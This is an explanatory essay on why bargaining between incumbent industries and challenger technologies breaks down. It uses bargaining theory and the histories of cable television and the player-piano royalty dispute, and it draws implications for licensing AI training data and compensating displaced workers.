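# Why bargaining breaks down when a technology threatens incumbents' existence

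## What a negotiated settlement needs

New technologies sometimes threaten to destroy an existing trade. In the twentieth century, American sheet music publishers, television broadcasters, film studios and record companies each saw a new machine or service as a threat to their business, and fought it in the courts, in Congress and before regulators. The established trade in such a dispute is the *incumbent*, and the firm or industry that introduces the technology is the *challenger*. Several of these disputes ended with the challenger still in business and paying the incumbent, but only after a long time. *Copyright's Communications Policy* (Wu, 2004) describes broadcasters and cable operators fighting from the late 1950s until 1976, when Congress wrote a payment scheme into the copyright statute. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face claims from owners of the works used to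 train their systems, and complaints from workers whose jobs those systems can do.

### Why fighting is a puzzle

Lawyers, lobbyists and years of delay use up money that the two sides could have shared. States that go to war also lose something by fighting, and both sides know this beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why they don't agree in advance on roughly the result a war would give them and avoid those losses. Most of his reasoning also applies to lawsuits and lobbying.

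Suppose that a prize is worth 1, that each side has a 0.5 chance of winning all of it, and that fighting destroys 0.2 of it whoever wins. This set-up follows *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006). Each side then expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from a fight, which is its *outside option*, the value it expects if there is no deal. The two outside options add up to 0.8, but a deal divides the full 1, so any split that gives one side between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both better off than fighting. These splits are the *bargaining range*.

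A side with poor chances of winning also has a bargaining range, but the deals in it are worse for that side. If it would win only one time in ten, it expects 0.08 from fighting and its opponent expects 0.72, so both prefer any deal that gives the weaker side between 0.08 and 0.28. The odds change which deals fall in the range but not its width, which is still the 0.2 that fighting would destroy.

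Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) made a more general version of this argument long before Fearon. It imagines a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's land, where a third steer would trample another $3 of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser must pay for damage, the third steer adds $3 to his yearly costs. If he need not pay, the farmer will offer up to $3 a year to keep the steer away, and the cattle-raiser gives up that money if he keeps it. Either way the steer costs him $3, so he adds it to the herd only if its meat brings in more. So long as bargaining costs nothing, the legal right determines who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

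For a new technology, this means the better way of doing things should win out whether or not the incumbent has a right to stop it. The legal scholars Calabresi and Melamed (1972) qualified this in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. Holding a right makes people richer, and richer people will pay more for what they want, so the outcome can depend somewhat on who holds the right at the start, even when bargaining is free.

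Coase called the assumption that bargaining is free very unrealistic. People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it, and the costs of doing so often stop deals that would otherwise go through. Coase also noted that a market in rights cannot start until somebody has settled who holds them. This is a problem for bargaining over new technologies, which tend to arrive before any court has decided whether an old right covers them.

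### Why rational parties still fight

Fearon gave three reasons why two rational sides might fail to reach a deal that both would prefer: they may have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, they may be unable to trust each other's promises, or the thing in dispute may be impossible to divide.

Private information can prevent a settlement by raising what each side expects to get from a fight. In the example above, suppose each side believes it has a 0.7 chance of winning. Each then expects 0.56 from a fight, and a prize worth 1 cannot give both sides that much. If the two sides are equally optimistic, a settlement remains possible unless each rates its chances above 0.625. Fearon argued that fully rational parties with the same facts should reach the same forecast, so a lasting disagreement means that at least one of them knows something the other does not. Simply telling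 the other side does not solve the problem, because an incumbent that would settle for 0.45 gains by insisting on 0.55, and its opponent knows that.

Fearon set aside two other sources of conflicting forecasts, emotion and the complexity of the world, because neither is a strictly rational explanation. In a fight over a new technology, they probably matter at least as much as secrets. Two honest analysts can study the same machine and disagree widely about who will use it in ten years.

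A *commitment problem* arises when both sides would prefer a deal but one of them will later be able to break it and gain by doing so. The other side expects this and refuses to sign, or attacks while it still can. Powell traced many such failures to large, rapid shifts in power between the parties, and a young industry that doubles in size every few years could plausibly cause one. Firms have an advantage over states because courts can enforce contracts between them, but only within the limits of the courts' power.

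Fearon found indivisible stakes the least convincing of the three reasons. Even rivals for the throne of Spain, he argued, could in principle have taken turns, and money or concessions on other matters can usually make up for what can't be divided. Mafia families have reportedly avoided costly wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. Powell went further and denied that indivisibility is a separate reason at all. If two sides would each win an indivisible prize half the time by fighting, they can toss a coin for it, and each then expects 0.5 instead of the 0.4 it would expect from fighting. The obstacle is that the loser of the toss may refuse to give up the prize. Arbitration likewise saves both parties the cost of a trial only if it binds them. In Powell's view, two reasons remain, information and commitment.

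Incumbents and challengers fight mostly over money, which they can divide well enough. The survival of a craft may be an exception, because some people would not give theirs up for any amount the other side could pay.

### The right to refuse and the right to be paid

What each side expects from a fight depends on the kind of right at stake. Calabresi and Melamed distinguished two main ways of protecting a right. Under a *right to refuse*, which lawyers call a property rule, others may use a thing only if the owner agrees to a price. Under a *liability rule*, others may use it without consent if they pay a price set by a court, an agency or a statute. Both can apply to the same house, since a neighbour who wants it must persuade the owner to sell, while a government that wants the land for a road can take it and pay compensation. In copyright law, a liability rule usually takes the form of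 a *statutory* (or compulsory) *licence*, which lets anyone use a work for a set fee.

To show why a society might choose the liability rule, Calabresi and Melamed imagined a tract of land that 1,000 people own in equal parcels. Each owner values a parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in all. A neighbouring town of 100,000 people would like a park there, and each resident would pay $100 for it, which makes $10 million. The park is worth $2 million more than the land, yet it may never open. Every owner can guess that the town would pay more than $8,000 a parcel, and if enough of them demand more than $10,000, the total exceeds what the town would pay. Refusing to sign, or signing last, in order to get more is called *holdout*. The deal can also fail if enough residents pretend not to care about parks and leave others to pay. Under the liability rule, officials value the parcels, pay the owners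 and tax the residents, and the park goes ahead.

The method's weakness is valuation. Officials have no good way to tell whether an owner who asks for $12,000 is bluffing or loves the place, so they pay the market price and accept that some owners will get less than the land is worth to them. Calabresi and Melamed thought a right to refuse was the more efficient rule where bargaining is easy, but many later articles dispute this, according to *Optional Law in Property*.

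In a dispute over technology, an owner with a secure right to refuse can shut the challenger down and will set its price for consent accordingly. Under a liability rule, the worst the challenger faces is paying a set fee, so the two sides only have the size of that fee to dispute.

### Owners and workers

Both kinds of right help only the people who hold them. A songwriter who owns a song can sue a company that copies it, but a café pianist replaced by a mechanical piano owns nothing that the machine uses. A *displaced worker*, someone whose job or trade a technology takes over, usually cannot sue over the loss unless a contract or statute allows it.

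Calabresi and Melamed argued that the law applies a rule even when it leaves a loss where it falls. Under that rule, the state grants the person who caused the loss a right to be free of liability, and will step in if the victim's friends try to collect by force. Employers who replace workers with machines hold a right of this sort, and legislators could have assigned it differently.

Coase's result implies that bargaining will reach the efficient arrangement, but that arrangement can still leave the workers poorer. If the employer holds the right, the workers would have to pay to keep their jobs, much as the farmer pays to keep the third steer away, and few workforces could raise the money.

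The width of the bargaining range equals the cost of the fight, so a group that can neither win in court nor make the change expensive has nothing to offer in return for a payment. Workers who want a settlement need some other way to impose a cost, such as a strike or legislation from a sympathetic legislature.

### Five conditions

From these arguments come five conditions for a settlement between an incumbent and a challenger.

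1. A price exists that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon's proof that one always does takes the size of the prize as fixed. Between rival trades it may shrink, because competition passes part of the incumbent's old profit to customers, and the challenger may then earn too little to make up the incumbent's loss.
2. The two sides roughly agree on what the law will do. Wu regards disagreement here as the main barrier in copyright disputes, and expects that settlement would be quick if everyone knew even the odds of the government acting one way or the other.
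3. They roughly agree on the harm. An incumbent that expects ruin will turn down a fee that would have more than covered its real losses.
4. The parties can sign up everyone whose consent the deal needs. Holdout is the obvious danger, and the plain cost of finding and paying thousands of people can be enough on its own.
5. The promises will hold, both the challenger's promise to keep paying and the incumbent's promise to stop fighting.

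These conditions pose different problems for owners and workers. Owners often disagree with challengers about the law, while workers with no legal claim seldom disagree with their employer about it, since both expect a court to award nothing. The harm to these workers can also be plain to everyone. Their difficulty is getting the employer to agree to pay anything, and then to keep that agreement once the machines are running.

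Failing to settle hurts the two sides, but not always the public. Wu argues that money spent on lobbying and lawsuits can be worthwhile if the dispute eventually lets the better technology through, because a government that ended it early by picking a winner might pick the wrong one.

### Five disputes

At least one of these conditions failed in each of five American disputes. In most of them several failed, so the last column gives only the one that each case illustrates best.

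| Dispute | Years | Incumbent | Challenger | Condition most at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable television | late 1950s–1976 | Television broadcasters | Cable operators | A price both prefer |
| Player piano | 1890s–1909 | Sheet-music publishers and composers | Makers of piano rolls and records | Agreement on the law |
| Video recorder | 1976–1984 | Film studios | Sony and other electronics makers | Agreement on the harm |
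| Radio | 1920s–1941 | Songwriters and music publishers | Radio stations | Signing everyone up |
| Napster (online sharing of music files) | 1999–2002 | Record companies | Napster | Promises that hold |

Five cases cannot prove much, and there will never be many more. Wu counts at best about one major new technology for distributing works per decade in the twentieth century. All five cases come from the United States, and copyright scholars picked them because they ended up in court or in legislation, so disputes that the parties settled quietly are probably missing. Radio fits the pattern loosely, since Wu found no incumbents who wanted to destroy it; the songwriters wanted it to prosper and to pay them. In all five cases, the threatened side consisted mainly of businesses and copyright owners. Unions, above all those of American musicians and dockworkers, provide closer evidence about displaced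 workers.

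## When blocking is worth more than any fee: cable television

If a challenger's arrival shrinks the total profit that it and the incumbent can divide, there may be no price that both prefer to fighting. American television broadcasters may well have faced this problem in the 1960s, when cable operators began importing programmes from distant cities.

### A bargaining range with nothing in it

Suppose a firm with a market to itself earns 100 a year. If a challenger enters, the incumbent's profit falls to 40, the challenger earns 50, and customers gain 60 from lower prices and wider choice. Entry costs the incumbent 60, so it will consent only for a fee of at least 60, but the challenger can pay at most the 50 it earns. No fee suits both firms, so an incumbent with the right to refuse entry will do so, even though entry would leave firms and customers together 50 better off.

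If the challenger earned 70 instead, any fee between 60 and 70 would leave both firms better off. Such a fee exists only if the two firms would earn more together after entry than the incumbent earned alone. The incumbent earned 100 alone, and together they would earn 90 in the first case and 110 in the second.

Coase's argument holds in this example only if customers can join the bargaining. They gain 60, so they could add the missing 10 to the challenger's 50, but millions of television viewers have no practical way to do that. The challenger can collect some of the viewers' gain by charging more, which is one way its profit might rise from 50 to 70.

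*Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Gilbert and Newbery, 1982) uses the same comparison to explain why a monopolist might patent inventions it never means to use. With the numbers above, a newcomer would pay up to 50 for a patent that let it into the market, and the monopolist would pay up to 60 to keep it out. The monopolist gets the patent and can leave it unused. This works only if the patent is the only way into the market. If rivals can invent around it, the monopolist has to keep buying patents, and the total cost may exceed what the monopoly is worth.

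Fearon's assumption of a fixed prize fails when the reward for winning the fight is a monopoly. In Powell's example, a fight destroyed a fifth of the prize and a deal avoided that loss. Here, an agreed entry cuts the firms' joint profit from 100 to 90, while a complete victory for the incumbent keeps it at 100. Both firms would like a deal in which the incumbent pays the challenger between 50 and 60 to stay away, but competition law generally forbids that, and customers would lose everything they stood to gain from the entry.

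Uncertainty about the law can restore a range of fees that both sides would accept. Suppose the incumbent has only an even chance of winning a veto, and the fight would cost each side 4. Fighting is then worth an expected 66 to the incumbent and 21 to the challenger. If they share the market, a fee between 26 and 29 leaves both better off. This narrow range disappears if fighting becomes much cheaper or the incumbent's chances improve a lot.

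### How cable became a rival

Cable television began in the late 1940s as a way to bring broadcasts to towns that mountains or distance had cut off. An operator put up a tall antenna, picked up the signals of the nearest stations and sent them along a wire to paying households. This gave the stations more viewers at no cost. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates American broadcasting, at first declined to get involved.

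By the late 1950s, according to Wu, broadcasters had begun to see cable as a threat. Cable operators could use microwave links to carry stations from other cities, and so could offer more channels than a household's own antenna would pick up. Broadcasters earned their money by selling audiences to advertisers. If households in St. Louis could watch a Memphis station, fewer of them would watch St. Louis stations, and advertisers there would pay less. The Memphis station would not gain what the St. Louis stations lost, because Memphis shops had no interest in customers in St. Louis. On this account, imported signals reduced broadcasters' total earnings, while cable operators collected subscriptions and paid nothing for the programmes.

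The FCC had its own reason to worry about cable. It wanted every community to have at least one local station, and it was counting on new ultra-high frequency (UHF) stations to give viewers more choice. Those stations had weak signals and small audiences, and the agency feared they would not survive the competition.

### The freeze

Broadcasters first asked the courts to treat cable retransmission as unfair competition. They lost in 1964, when a federal appeals court held that any remedy had to come from copyright law. They did better at the FCC, whose 1966 rules required cable systems to carry local stations and stopped them from duplicating local programmes. The rules also barred systems from bringing distant signals into the 100 largest television markets unless the agency found, after a hearing, that this would serve the public interest. In May 1966, as Chief Judge Bazelon recounted,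 the FCC ordered a cable company in Toledo, Ohio, that supplied nine stations from Toledo, Detroit, Lansing and Windsor to drop the Lansing station. The U.S. Copyright Office's *The Cable and Satellite Carrier Compulsory Licenses* (1992) describes the practical result of the FCC's proceedings as a freeze on distant signals, which lasted into the early 1970s.

In December 1968 the FCC proposed to replace the hearings with bargaining. A cable system would be able to import a distant station into a large market only if that station consented, giving that station a veto. The hearings under the 1966 rules were automatic and did not depend on any broadcaster's objection, as the FCC's chairman, Dean Burch, explained in a statement attached to the agency's *Cable Television Report and Order* (1972). This differs from Wu's account, in which the 1966 rules already gave local broadcasters a veto.

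Hardly any station consented. Wu cites a 1976 study that found a single consent between 1968 and 1972, but the FCC's *Amendment of Part 74, Subpart K, of the Commission's Rules and Regulations* (1970) had already listed two proceedings in which it had approved consents on a limited basis, so the exact count is uncertain. Wu thinks the most likely explanation is that broadcasters were trying to starve a rival, though he allows that the arrangement may not have had enough time to work. Veraldi (1994), in *Newscasts as Property*, also doubts that any station would have agreed in the anti-cable climate of the time, and sees the proposal as a way to keep distant signals out.

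The numerical example needs an adjustment to fit that reading, because the station with the veto was not the one that stood to lose. A New York station would lose no advertising if households in Philadelphia watched it. It could still have had reason to refuse, because if New York stations sold their signals into Philadelphia, Philadelphia stations could sell theirs into New York, and broadcasters in both cities would end up with smaller audiences. Some stations may also have had no right to consent. The film company United Artists forbade stations that showed its films to let cable systems carry them, because a film that had already reached a town by cable was harder to sell to a station there.

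Cable operators may not have asked for consent very often, either. The FCC invited them to test the consent rule in a large market, but according to its 1970 notice, they showed no interest. They were pressing Congress for a law that would let them carry distant stations, and an operator that expects to get programmes cheaply next year has little reason to bargain for them this year. The missing consents are therefore good evidence that bargaining had stalled, but weaker evidence that no fee could have satisfied both sides.

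The same notice proposed an unusual way to make up the broadcasters' losses. Cable systems in the 100 largest markets could each import four distant stations, but would have to replace those stations' advertisements with ones that local stations had sold, giving priority to local UHF stations. A station that lost viewers to a distant channel would then earn advertising revenue from that channel, which the FCC expected to more than offset the loss. Systems would also pay 5 per cent of their subscription revenue to public broadcasting, or about $3 a year for each subscriber. The FCC did not adopt this plan, and its 1972 rules set quotas for distant signals instead.

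### Why the two sides settled

While the freeze held, the copyright claims went through the courts. United Artists had sued Fortnightly, which ran cable systems in small West Virginia towns, and had won at trial and on appeal. The Supreme Court reversed in 1968, reasoning that a cable system was in effect a better antenna, and that a viewer's antenna doesn't "perform" a programme. Justice Fortas, who dissented, acknowledged more openly that full liability might kill the new medium and that no liability might let it overpower local stations. The government's lawyer had suggested a compromise in which cable systems would be liable but would have an implied licence wherever reception was poor. The justices left any such compromise to Congress.

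Broadcasters now depended on the FCC to hold cable back. They also hoped that a second lawsuit, by the network CBS against the large cable company Teleprompter, would go differently because it concerned distant signals. Wu gives several reasons why this position looked less secure by 1971. New commissioners could undo the FCC's rules far more easily than Congress could undo a statute, and evidence was mounting that cable did less harm to television than broadcasters had claimed. Cable was also gaining political influence. Its subscribers had tripled between 1966 and 1970, to about 4.5 million, through growth in the small towns where the freeze did not apply.

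Many broadcasters had meanwhile invested in cable, and by 1966 they had a stake in 30 per cent of cable companies. In Rightmire's survey, most commercial station managers were pessimistic about cable, but those with money in it were more favourable. Such a stake cannot by itself create a fee that both sides would accept. In the example, an incumbent that owns a fifth of the challenger gets back 10 of the challenger's 50 and would accept a fee of 50, but the other owners now have only 40 to pay it with. The stake matters more if the cable system operates in another station's market, because the investing broadcaster then collects the profit while that station bears the loss. Such investments would have weakened the broadcasters' common interest in blocking cable.

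The threat to the freeze probably mattered more. In August 1971 the FCC sent Congress a plan for letting distant signals into the large markets. Burch and the White House's telecommunications office then brought broadcasters, cable operators and copyright owners together to negotiate. Burch told them that if they failed to agree, he would propose to go ahead with the August plan, so broadcasters could no longer count on the freeze if the talks failed. In the example, suppose the incumbent's chance of keeping its rival out drops to one in ten. It then expects 46 from fighting, before costs. If the fight would cost each side 1, both would prefer any fee between 5 and 6 to fighting.

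According to Burch, each group also had something to fear. Broadcasters worried that Teleprompter would win its case, cable operators worried that it would lose, and copyright owners wanted to protect their income from the largest markets. He thought copyright owners were the most willing to sign, followed by cable operators, with broadcasters "a very distant third".

The Consensus Agreement followed in November 1971. Cable operators accepted for the first time that they should pay copyright owners, under a system Congress would design, and the FCC loosened its limits on distant signals. In the largest markets, a local station that had bought exclusive rights to a programme could make cable systems black out the same programme on imported channels. One commissioner, Nicholas Johnson, objected that the talks were held in private with nobody representing the public or small-market stations,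 and that the other commissioners then had to accept or reject the package as a whole. Burch replied that the commissioners had debated every detail and voted openly. Another commissioner, Robert Bartley, voted for the rules but thought they still shut cable out of most of the largest cities.

The agreement came under strain in 1974, when the Supreme Court decided the second case in Teleprompter's favour. It held that a cable system did not perform a programme even when it brought the signal from as far as 450 miles away. The next year a Teleprompter representative told Congress that the agreement had been "pushed down the throat of the cable television industry" and that cable should still pay nothing. The company wanted to leave the deal because its position without one had improved. This is a mild form of the commitment problem that mattered most in the Napster dispute. The main trade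 associations kept to the agreement. The ruling had freed cable operators from copyright claims under the old law, but the FCC's limits remained and Congress could still write a harsher law.

### What the statutory licence paid, and to whom

Congress put the copyright half of the bargain into the Copyright Act of 1976 as a statutory licence, which it had already used for recorded music in 1909. A cable system could retransmit any broadcast that the FCC allowed it to carry, provided that it did so simultaneously and did not alter the programmes or advertisements. In return it paid a royalty twice a year. Small systems paid a flat percentage of their receipts. Larger ones paid a percentage that rose with the number of distant stations they carried, and a distant network station counted for a quarter as much as an independent one. They paid almost nothing for local stations, because legislators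 assumed that improving local broadcasters' reception did them no harm.

Neither broadcasters nor copyright owners could now refuse. The U.S. Copyright Office reports that total royalties grew from $13 million in 1978 to $165 million in 1990. By then more than 51 million households had cable, so the licence cost a little over $3 per household that year.

Most of the royalty money went to the producers of syndicated programmes and to sports leagues. Broadcasters, whose trade cable had threatened, received little or nothing, because the royalties went to programme owners and stations owned few of the programmes they showed. Broadcasters valued the settlement mainly for the exclusive rights they had won in the large markets. The FCC abolished those rights in 1980, along with its last limits on distant signals, citing the lack of evidence of harm and the existence of the royalty.

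By Wu's figures, cable then grew from nearly ten million subscribers in 1975 to nearly forty million in 1985. This does not prove that the licence caused the growth. Cable had tripled in four years during the freeze, growing about 32 per cent a year, compared with about 15 per cent a year between 1975 and 1985. But the freeze had mostly affected the cities, and after 1975 cable added about three million subscribers a year, up from fewer than one million. Satellites also began to deliver new channels to cable systems nationwide in those years, which would have made cable attractive under almost any copyright rule.

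Broadcasting survived cable. The Copyright Office counted 86 independent stations in 1976 and 380 by the early 1990s. It also reported that most stations made a profit, although the three big networks had lost a large share of their audience. Cable even helped the UHF stations the FCC had set out to protect, because a weak signal looks as good as a strong one when it arrives by wire. A price acceptable to both sides may therefore have existed all along, and broadcasters may have overestimated what they would lose.

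A government can also set a price too high. When the royalty tribunal raised the rates for newly permitted distant signals from January 1983, some operators announced they would stop carrying those signals, according to the Congressional Research Service (1983). Viewers lost some channels but the operators stayed in business, whereas a refusal in 1970 could have kept operators out of a city altogether.

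### Why the same veto produces deals after 1992

Broadcasters still wanted a share of cable subscription revenue, and in 1992 Congress gave them a right to refuse much like the one the FCC had proposed in 1968. Every three years, each station can choose either to demand that local cable systems carry it or to bargain with them, in which case they may not carry its signal without its consent. Congress kept the statutory licence, although the Copyright Office had advised against adding this right while the licence remained, since a station could then withhold a signal that the licence was supposed to make available.

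Broadcasters made deals with cable systems but got less than they had hoped for. By the October 1993 deadline, few stations had obtained any cash. Veraldi found that many had instead taken space on cable systems for new channels of their own. A Pittsburgh station got a local news channel that its manager had wanted for five years, and the Fox network used its affiliates' consent to get a new cable channel for itself. In small markets, many stations demanded carriage without bargaining.

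The veto worked differently because refusing carriage no longer protected a monopoly. More than 60 per cent of households with a television had cable by then, and systems commonly offered 50 channels or more. A station that withheld its signal would lose a large part of its audience, while the operator would still have plenty of other channels to sell. If carriage is worth 20 a year to the station in advertising and 30 to the operator in subscriptions, the operator gains from any fee below 30 and the station gains even with no fee. This helps to explain why so many stations settled without cash in 1993. A station with popular local news could hold out for more, since the operator had no substitute for it.

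Wu likewise argues that broadcasters would have controlled the development of cable if the courts had given them this right in 1961. By 1992, however, Congress was describing cable as the dominant way of delivering television, and broadcasters needed it.

Talks still break down, and the station then withdraws its signal, so subscribers lose the channel until the two sides agree. The Copyright Office raised this possibility before the law passed, and by 2011 the problem was serious enough that the FCC's *Amendment of the Commission's Rules Related to Retransmission Consent* listed reducing these disruptions among its aims. Blackouts can happen even when the bargaining range is wide, because neither side knows exactly how many subscribers would cancel or how many viewers would do without the station, and each has a reason to exaggerate its resolve. A blackout tests those claims, but the station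 loses advertising audience from the first day and the operator risks losing customers. The freeze of the 1960s, by contrast, cost broadcasters almost nothing to maintain, so delay put no pressure on them to settle.

### Why courts refused broadcasters a veto

In *Copyright and Control over New Technologies of Dissemination*, the legal scholar Ginsburg (2001) identified a pattern in cases like these. When copyright owners try to eliminate a new way of distributing works, courts tend to find no infringement if they don't think it harms the owners. When owners want to take part in the new market and be paid, courts and Congress tend to side with them.

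Cable fits this fairly well. The Supreme Court twice refused to give broadcasters and programme owners control while cable was weak, and Congress gave stations a veto once they could no longer use it to destroy cable. The 1968 case alone fits less well, because the plaintiff was a film company that might have been happy to collect fees from cable systems. The majority opinion also rests on a comparison with antennas and does not discuss motives. The best evidence that the justices were thinking about cable's survival comes from Fortas, who dissented.

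Courts may also refuse a veto because they struggle to grant anything less. If the justices had found Fortnightly liable, every programme owner could have demanded any price or shut the system down. A fixed fee, with a body to adjust it and rules for sharing it out, needs a statute. By finding no infringement, the Court left cable operators in business and gave copyright owners a strong reason to go to Congress. Noti-Victor, in *Copyright's Law of Dissemination*, treats statutory licences of this kind partly as a way to help newcomers enter markets where owners of large collections of works could otherwise shut them out. Picker (2013), in *Copyright and Technology*, calls them exercises in political dealing and political power. Cable fits both descriptions, since the licence let a new industry in on terms that largely followed what the organised groups had agreed among themselves.

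### What this implies for AI

If courts or legislators give owners of works a right to refuse AI training, the effect will depend on what each owner stands to lose. A newspaper with an archive that few people read loses almost nothing if a developer trains on it, so it would accept nearly any fee. A publisher that gets many of its readers through an AI assistant is like a television station after 1992, because it would lose readers as well as fees if it refused. Owners like these can use a veto to get paid.

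A picture library that expects its customers to switch to generated images is closer to the broadcasters of the 1960s. With the numbers from the example, it wants 60 from a developer that can pay 50. But its refusal keeps the image generator off the market only if the developer cannot find enough pictures elsewhere. If the developer can, a library that refuses ends up with 40 and no fee, so it would do better to accept almost any offer. That offer will reflect how much the library's pictures improve the product, which may be far less than the library will lose. If all the picture libraries refused together, they could credibly ask for the full 60, and again no fee would be acceptable to both sides.

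In that situation a statutory licence allows the technology to operate, but it can't make the developer pay more than it earns. A fee of 45 would leave the developer with 5 and the libraries 15 short of their old income. A levy on users of the image generator could cover that shortfall, and users would still be 45 better off than before. Someone would have to estimate all of these figures, and the cable royalties suggest that such estimates can be badly wrong.

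The licence would also pay whoever owns the works, as it did in cable. An illustrator who has sold her copyrights would get nothing from it, and neither would a bookkeeper whose job doesn't depend on copyright. The advertising plan that the FCC proposed in 1970 is a better model for them, because it would have directed money to the stations that were losing viewers, whether or not they owned the programmes. Officials would not have had to measure each loss, since the advertising slots would have become more valuable as more viewers moved to the imported channels. Giving displaced workers a share of the revenue from the service that replaces them would work similarly, because the payment would grow as the service took over more of their work.

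## When nobody can predict the law: the player piano

In the early 1900s, American music publishers fought the makers of player pianos and phonograph records over whether copyright would cover mechanical copies of songs. The two sides reached a deal within about a year of the publishers' loss in the Supreme Court, and the payment scheme they agreed on is still in force.

### Why both sides pay to persuade the government

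Wu compares such fights with those between domestic manufacturers and cheaper foreign rivals, except that the incumbent asks for copyright protection instead of a tariff. The challenger can supply the same songs or programmes better or more cheaply, partly because of its technology and perhaps partly because it doesn't pay for the works.

The incumbent may try to drive the challenger out, usually by getting a law or ruling that denies it the works it needs. Or the incumbent may let the challenger operate but seek a charge that takes as much of the extra profit as possible. The challenger spends part of that profit on resisting. Spending on lobbying and litigation makes sense for both sides because it sometimes works and nobody can predict when. Courts, Congress and regulators may each take a different side, and even a favourable law may prove hard to enforce.

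Sometimes the incumbent does win. *Free Culture* (Lessig, 2004) describes how RCA, the dominant company in AM radio, used its influence with the FCC against FM, a clearer-sounding system that Edwin Armstrong had patented in 1933. RCA hired a former head of the FCC in 1936 but at first had no success. After the Second World War, the FCC moved FM to a different band of frequencies and cut the power of FM stations, which slowed FM's spread.

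### How much disagreement a settlement can survive

Wu's view that disagreement about the odds prevents early settlement comes from the economics of lawsuits, in particular a textbook by the judge Richard Posner. A simple formula gives how large the disagreement must be to prevent settlement.

Suppose that the incumbent takes an amount *J* from the challenger if it wins, and nothing if it loses. It believes it will win with probability *p*, and fighting costs it *c*, so it expects *pJ* − *c* from a fight and won't settle for less. The challenger believes the incumbent will win with probability *q*, and its own costs are *d*. It expects to lose *qJ* + *d* and won't pay more than that. A payment that suits both exists only if

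(*p* − *q*) × *J* ≤ *c* + *d*

The left side is the disagreement about the odds, turned into money. The right side is what the two save by not fighting.

If *p* is 0.6, *q* is 0.4 and each side's costs are 5, then with a stake of 100 the incumbent wants at least 55 and the challenger will pay at most 45. Their disagreement is worth 20, more than the 10 they would save by settling, so they fight. With a stake of 40, the incumbent wants at least 19 and the challenger will pay up to 21. The disagreement is worth 8, less than the saving, so they can settle even though neither has changed its mind about the law.

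A technology that threatens a whole trade raises the stake *J*, so a small difference of opinion is enough to cause a long fight. With costs still at 5 each, the two sides can settle only if their estimates differ by at most 0.1 when the stake is 100, or 0.01 when it is 1,000.

This effect depends on costs growing more slowly than the stake. If the costs in the example had grown in proportion, to 12.5 each, the two sides could have settled at a stake of 100 as well. The assumption seems reasonable for a test case, because arguing about the meaning of one word in a statute costs much the same whether the case affects two songs or every song in the country. Lobbying budgets probably rise with the stakes, so the effect may be weaker in Congress than in court.

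The formula also assumes that the incumbent gains exactly what the challenger loses, which was doubtful for the cable freeze. That assumption fits the piano-roll dispute better, since many of the composers' complaints were about not being paid.

### A million rolls and no royalties

A player piano uses air pressure to play notes. As a perforated paper roll passes over a row of ducts, each hole lets air into a duct, which triggers a note. Manufacturers could make a roll by marking up sheet music for a cutter, copying a competitor's roll, or having a pianist play an instrument that recorded the performance as holes.

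According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), 70,000 to 75,000 player pianos were in use in the United States in 1902, and between 1 million and 1.5 million rolls were made that year. Record makers had sold 2.8 million records by 1899. None of these manufacturers paid the owners of the songs. A manufacturer could buy one copy of the sheet music and use it to make rolls or records for tens of thousands of listeners.

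Both sides took their case to Congress, and they disagreed about the harm as well as the law. The bandleader and composer John Philip Sousa told a hearing in 1906 that talking machines would ruin American music, and that evolution would remove people's vocal cords as it had removed the tail. The Authors and Composers' Copyright League wrote in 1907 that once a cheap machine had played a song, "it is dead as far as the public is concerned". Frank Dyer, who spoke for the talking-machine makers, claimed that selling records inevitably sold sheet music too.

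Composers kept writing, despite the League's fear that they would stop. The Engelberg Center, a research centre at New York University, points out that George Gershwin and Cole Porter were still children in 1908, and that nearly all the great American standards came later. But this is weak evidence of what unpaid copying would have done, because Congress gave songwriters a royalty in 1909.

Manufacturers feared, more specifically, that a new copyright would hand the whole business to one of them. Howlett Davis, an inventor of mechanical players, described an "octopus" with the Aeolian Company, which made the best-selling player piano, as its head and brains, the Music Publishers' Association as its body and the composers as its suckers. The worry was reasonable, because if publishers gained the right to refuse permission and then granted it only to Aeolian, its competitors would be selling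 machines with no current songs to play.

Davis had his own patents to protect, so his testimony is weak evidence of a plot. Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* reports that the Apollo Company asked the Supreme Court to dismiss the appeal even though it had already won in two lower courts. Possibly the lawsuit was a test case with a willing defendant, and Aeolian expected the publishers to lose and wanted to get out before the ruling. If so, Aeolian was a challenger that had joined the incumbents, and Wu's account of a contest between two sides is too simple for this case.

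### A roll is not a copy

White-Smith, a Boston music publisher, owned the copyrights in "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe". Apollo sold piano rolls of both. The law gave White-Smith the sole right to copy its compositions, and the publisher's lawyer argued that this right protected the order of the notes in whatever form somebody recorded it. He reasoned that music is meant for the ear as writing is for the eye.

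The Court disagreed in February 1908. It held that a copy of a composition had to be a written or printed record in notation that people could read, and hardly anyone could read a perforated roll. Lower courts had decided such cases this way since 1888, and Congress had amended the statute without correcting them, which the justices could treat as acceptance. The Court left any hardship to composers for Congress to address. Justice Holmes accepted the result but wrote that, in principle, anything that mechanically reproduces the sounds ought to count as a copy.

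Wu thinks the case could have gone either way. That may overstate the publishers' chances, since they had lost over perforated strips in 1888, over phonograph records in 1901 and in both lower courts in this case. A well-advised publisher should have put its chances in court well below half. Congress was probably harder to predict. By 1906 the publishers had obtained a draft bill that would have given composers full control over mechanical recordings, and no one knew whether it would pass.

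The stake had also grown while the case went through the courts. When White-Smith sued, the record trade "knew nothing and cared less" about the case, according to The Talking Machine World's *Decision in Famous Copyright Suit* (1908). When the ruling came, the same trade paper called it one of great importance to record makers.

### Why a defeat led to a deal

The publishers and manufacturers settled in 1908, and Congress enacted the settlement in March 1909. In Wu's account, the publishers had learned that neither the courts nor Congress was likely to give them a full right to refuse, and without a deal their income would keep shrinking. The manufacturers had won in court, but Congress could still pass something like the 1906 bill.

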